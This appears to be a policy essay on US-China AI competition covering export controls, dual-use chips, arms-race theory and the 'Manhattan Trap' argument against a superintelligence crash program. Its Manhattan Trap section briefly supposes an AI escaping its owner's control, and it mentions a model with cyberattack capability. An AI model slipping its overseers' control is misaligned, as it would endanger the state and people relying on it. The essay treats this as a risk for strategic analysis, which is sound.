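Many American leaders assume that China would use a lead against the United States. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". Bessent argued in November that an American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using.

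Chinese state media attribute a different motive to the Americans. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes experts who claimed that supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China. The Global Times published the article, so it is better evidence of what Beijing wants people to hear than of what its leaders privately think. But if China's leaders do believe this claim, American restraint won't reassure them. Between September and November they saw one of Amodei's requests, the curb on remote access, become a rule, while no American law slowed AI development. Members of Congress had proposed that curb in 2025, well before Amodei's essay, though a suspicious official could easily overlook this.

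China clearly wants to be strong in AI. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Whether China is racing toward general or superhuman AI is a separate question.

More recent Chinese documents emphasize using AI. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance and a focus on applications. The "AI Plus" policy, published that August, aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation, and none of its main targets is a superhuman system. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* concludes that Chinese developers are competing in different ways from American developers, because of both government policy and limits on their industry.

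There is evidence on the other side too. In 2023 the Politburo called for attention to "general artificial intelligence", although the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. DeepSeek's founder has said the company's goal is artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that its ultimate aim was superintelligence. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic's Mythos model has worried Beijing because of what it could do in a cyberattack, and Chinese companies are trying to build their own versions.

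The public record is consistent with a Chinese government that wants widespread adoption of AI and Chinese companies that also want to build frontier models. A secret state program is possible, but the number of chips and amount of power it would need would make it hard to hide. The record cannot show how much of the emphasis on applications is a choice. If Chinese firms are avoiding the most expensive training runs because they lack chips, they may start them once domestic chips improve. American officials who cite export controls as the reason China is behind should expect this, while those who see a settled preference for adoption should expect firms to keep focusing on applications even if chips suddenly became abundant.

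### Chips and models with two uses

In Jervis's account of the security dilemma, states can reassure each other more easily when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. But AI chips look the same whatever they are used for. A data center can train a customer-service model one month and a military model the next, and satellite photographs of the building would not show the difference.

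Suppose American analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that a Chinese company will use a large order of chips for military work. If a civilian company would have placed the same order, the analysts have no reason to change their estimate. They can learn more only if the company does something a civilian company would not do. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology, makes military and civilian buyers harder to tell apart. The Commerce Department cited this policy as one of its reasons for the 2022 export controls on chips.

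The United States restricted both military and civilian buyers because it could not separate them. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) describes earlier policy as mainly targeting items that had likely military uses or would erode an American advantage. The broader controls made American intentions harder to read, because a rule meant to slow China's armed forces also slows its hospitals and car makers. Beijing finds this hard to distinguish from an attempt to keep China poor. An editorial in China Daily (2022) accused Washington of "weaponizing tech before its application for any purpose".

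AI models pose the same problem as chips, because a system that finds software flaws can help its owner repair them or exploit them. If China builds its own version of Mythos to protect its networks, American officials will see a new means of attack, and Chinese officials will see American defensive systems the same way.

### Is it a race?

Military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race when Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, wrote *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, but it has grown since. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in fiscal 2026, compared with an estimated $5 billion for 2020. That growth of about 18 percent a year would pass Wallace's 10 percent test if the figures were comparable, but the newer one includes many drones. It is also still under 2 percent of the defense budget.

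The history Scharre recounts shows that a country can lose badly without an arms race. In 1790 China produced about a third of the world's manufactured goods. By 1900 it produced 6 percent and Europe 62 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land.

Arbel and Tokson reject the word "race" for a different reason. They argue that the space race had a finish line, landing on the Moon, but AI has none, so any lead is temporary. A country could win permanently only by conquering the other, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. They also argue that a leader's progress helps its rivals catch up, because knowledge leaks through publications, distillation, staff who change jobs and espionage. Their main example is DeepSeek's R1. They concede that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the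 most advanced chipmaking machines, which depend on manufacturing skill that is hard to copy.

The usual reply is that AI may soon improve itself, so even a small lead could become decisive. The advantage from a six-month lead depends on how capability grows. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every two months, the leader is always 8 times as capable. But if capability starts from zero and rises by the same amount every year, the leader's advantage shrinks over time, to 5 percent once the rival has been developing for ten years.

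Arbel and Tokson expect returns to diminish, with hardware and electricity as the final bottlenecks, and think rivals would catch up soon after entering the same cycle. But if growth stays exponential, a rival that starts six months later stays six months behind unless it can copy the leader. This objection is stronger now than when they wrote in May 2026, because Amodei reports that AI is already speeding up its own development. Still, even an eightfold advantage might not be decisive. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, so a more capable AI may have no way to disable them.

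### Does talk of a race create one?

According to Arbel and Tokson, talk of a race can be self-fulfilling. One country invests because it believes it is in a race, the other sees hostile intent and invests too, and each round of investment seems to confirm that the race is real. Novikov and Chkhartishvili's phantom rivals work the same way. The missile gap is a partial precedent.

For this to happen, the talk has to change policy at home, the rival has to notice, and the rival has to respond to the talk itself. There is some evidence for the first step, since American politicians and lobbyists have repeatedly cited the race with China as a reason for light regulation, although some of them would have opposed regulation anyway. The second step is easy to document. China Daily quoted Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead within weeks of the chip controls.

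The third step is the weak one. China's chip fund and its 2017 AI plan came before most of the American race talk. Since 2022, US export controls on chips have given China a reason to make its own, whether or not anyone calls the contest a race. To isolate the effect of the talk, a researcher would need to compare Chinese budgets before and after a speech or slogan that came without new restrictions.

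Talk of an AI race hasn't ruled out cooperation. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, called in September for shared "guardrails and brakes, rather than engaging in an arms race", as quoted in *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). That month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Race talk probably does more to make restraint politically harder at home than to provoke the rival directly.

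### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a crash program for superintelligence modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended one for artificial general intelligence in 2024. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that such a race would defeat its own purpose. They accept two assumptions that supporters of the race rely on: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

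- **War.** If the technology could overcome a nuclear deterrent, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centers before the work was finished, in the hope of keeping the war limited.
- **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger its owner. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities rose very quickly, which is when control is hardest.
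- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled the system could dominate their own country too, so a project meant to protect American democracy might end it.

A state that races would have to survive all three dangers. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 1 to each state, a successful race 1.5, and failure 0. A state with an 80 percent chance of surviving each danger has a 51 percent chance of surviving them all, so racing alone is worth about 0.77, which is less than restraint. If the chance is 95 percent for each danger, racing alone is worth about 1.29. Below the break-even point of about 87 percent, the states are in a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Above it, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as each would rather race than be left behind.

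The conclusion therefore depends on how large the dangers are, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. Even in a stag hunt, a state that expects its rival to race will race too, so the argument supports a verified agreement but not stopping alone.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to have few links to the wider economy. This is doubtful in 2026, because the strongest models come from companies that sell them to the public, and the same data centers serve customers and train the next model. Neither government has threatened those data centers with military force, which suggests that neither yet believes a decisive advantage is close, or that each thinks it can still win. Katzke and Futerman allow for the second possibility, but it would mean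 that the race is close.

Keeping a general lead in AI is a more modest aim than racing to superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish the two. A leader who is a year ahead could spend some of that time on safety work. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this, because a team far enough ahead has room to be careful. A lead could also protect the United States if China turned out to be as hostile as its critics fear. But these benefits require the leader to use the time, and Hegseth argued in his memo for spending less of it on caution. It also matters how the lead is kept. *As Large of a Lead as Possible* (Klumpp and Hensing, 2024) favors winning the voluntary support of allies, and Lee's question about how China could cooperate on safety while losing access to chips still has no good answer.

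The two governments have begun with smaller steps. The incident channel resulted from Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that a dialogue planned for Shenzhen in November would include sharing test methods. Trump and Xi met there on November 19 and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. The pledge on military decisions would also be hard to check, because a software change could take the human out of a weapon system without altering anything an inspector could see from outside.
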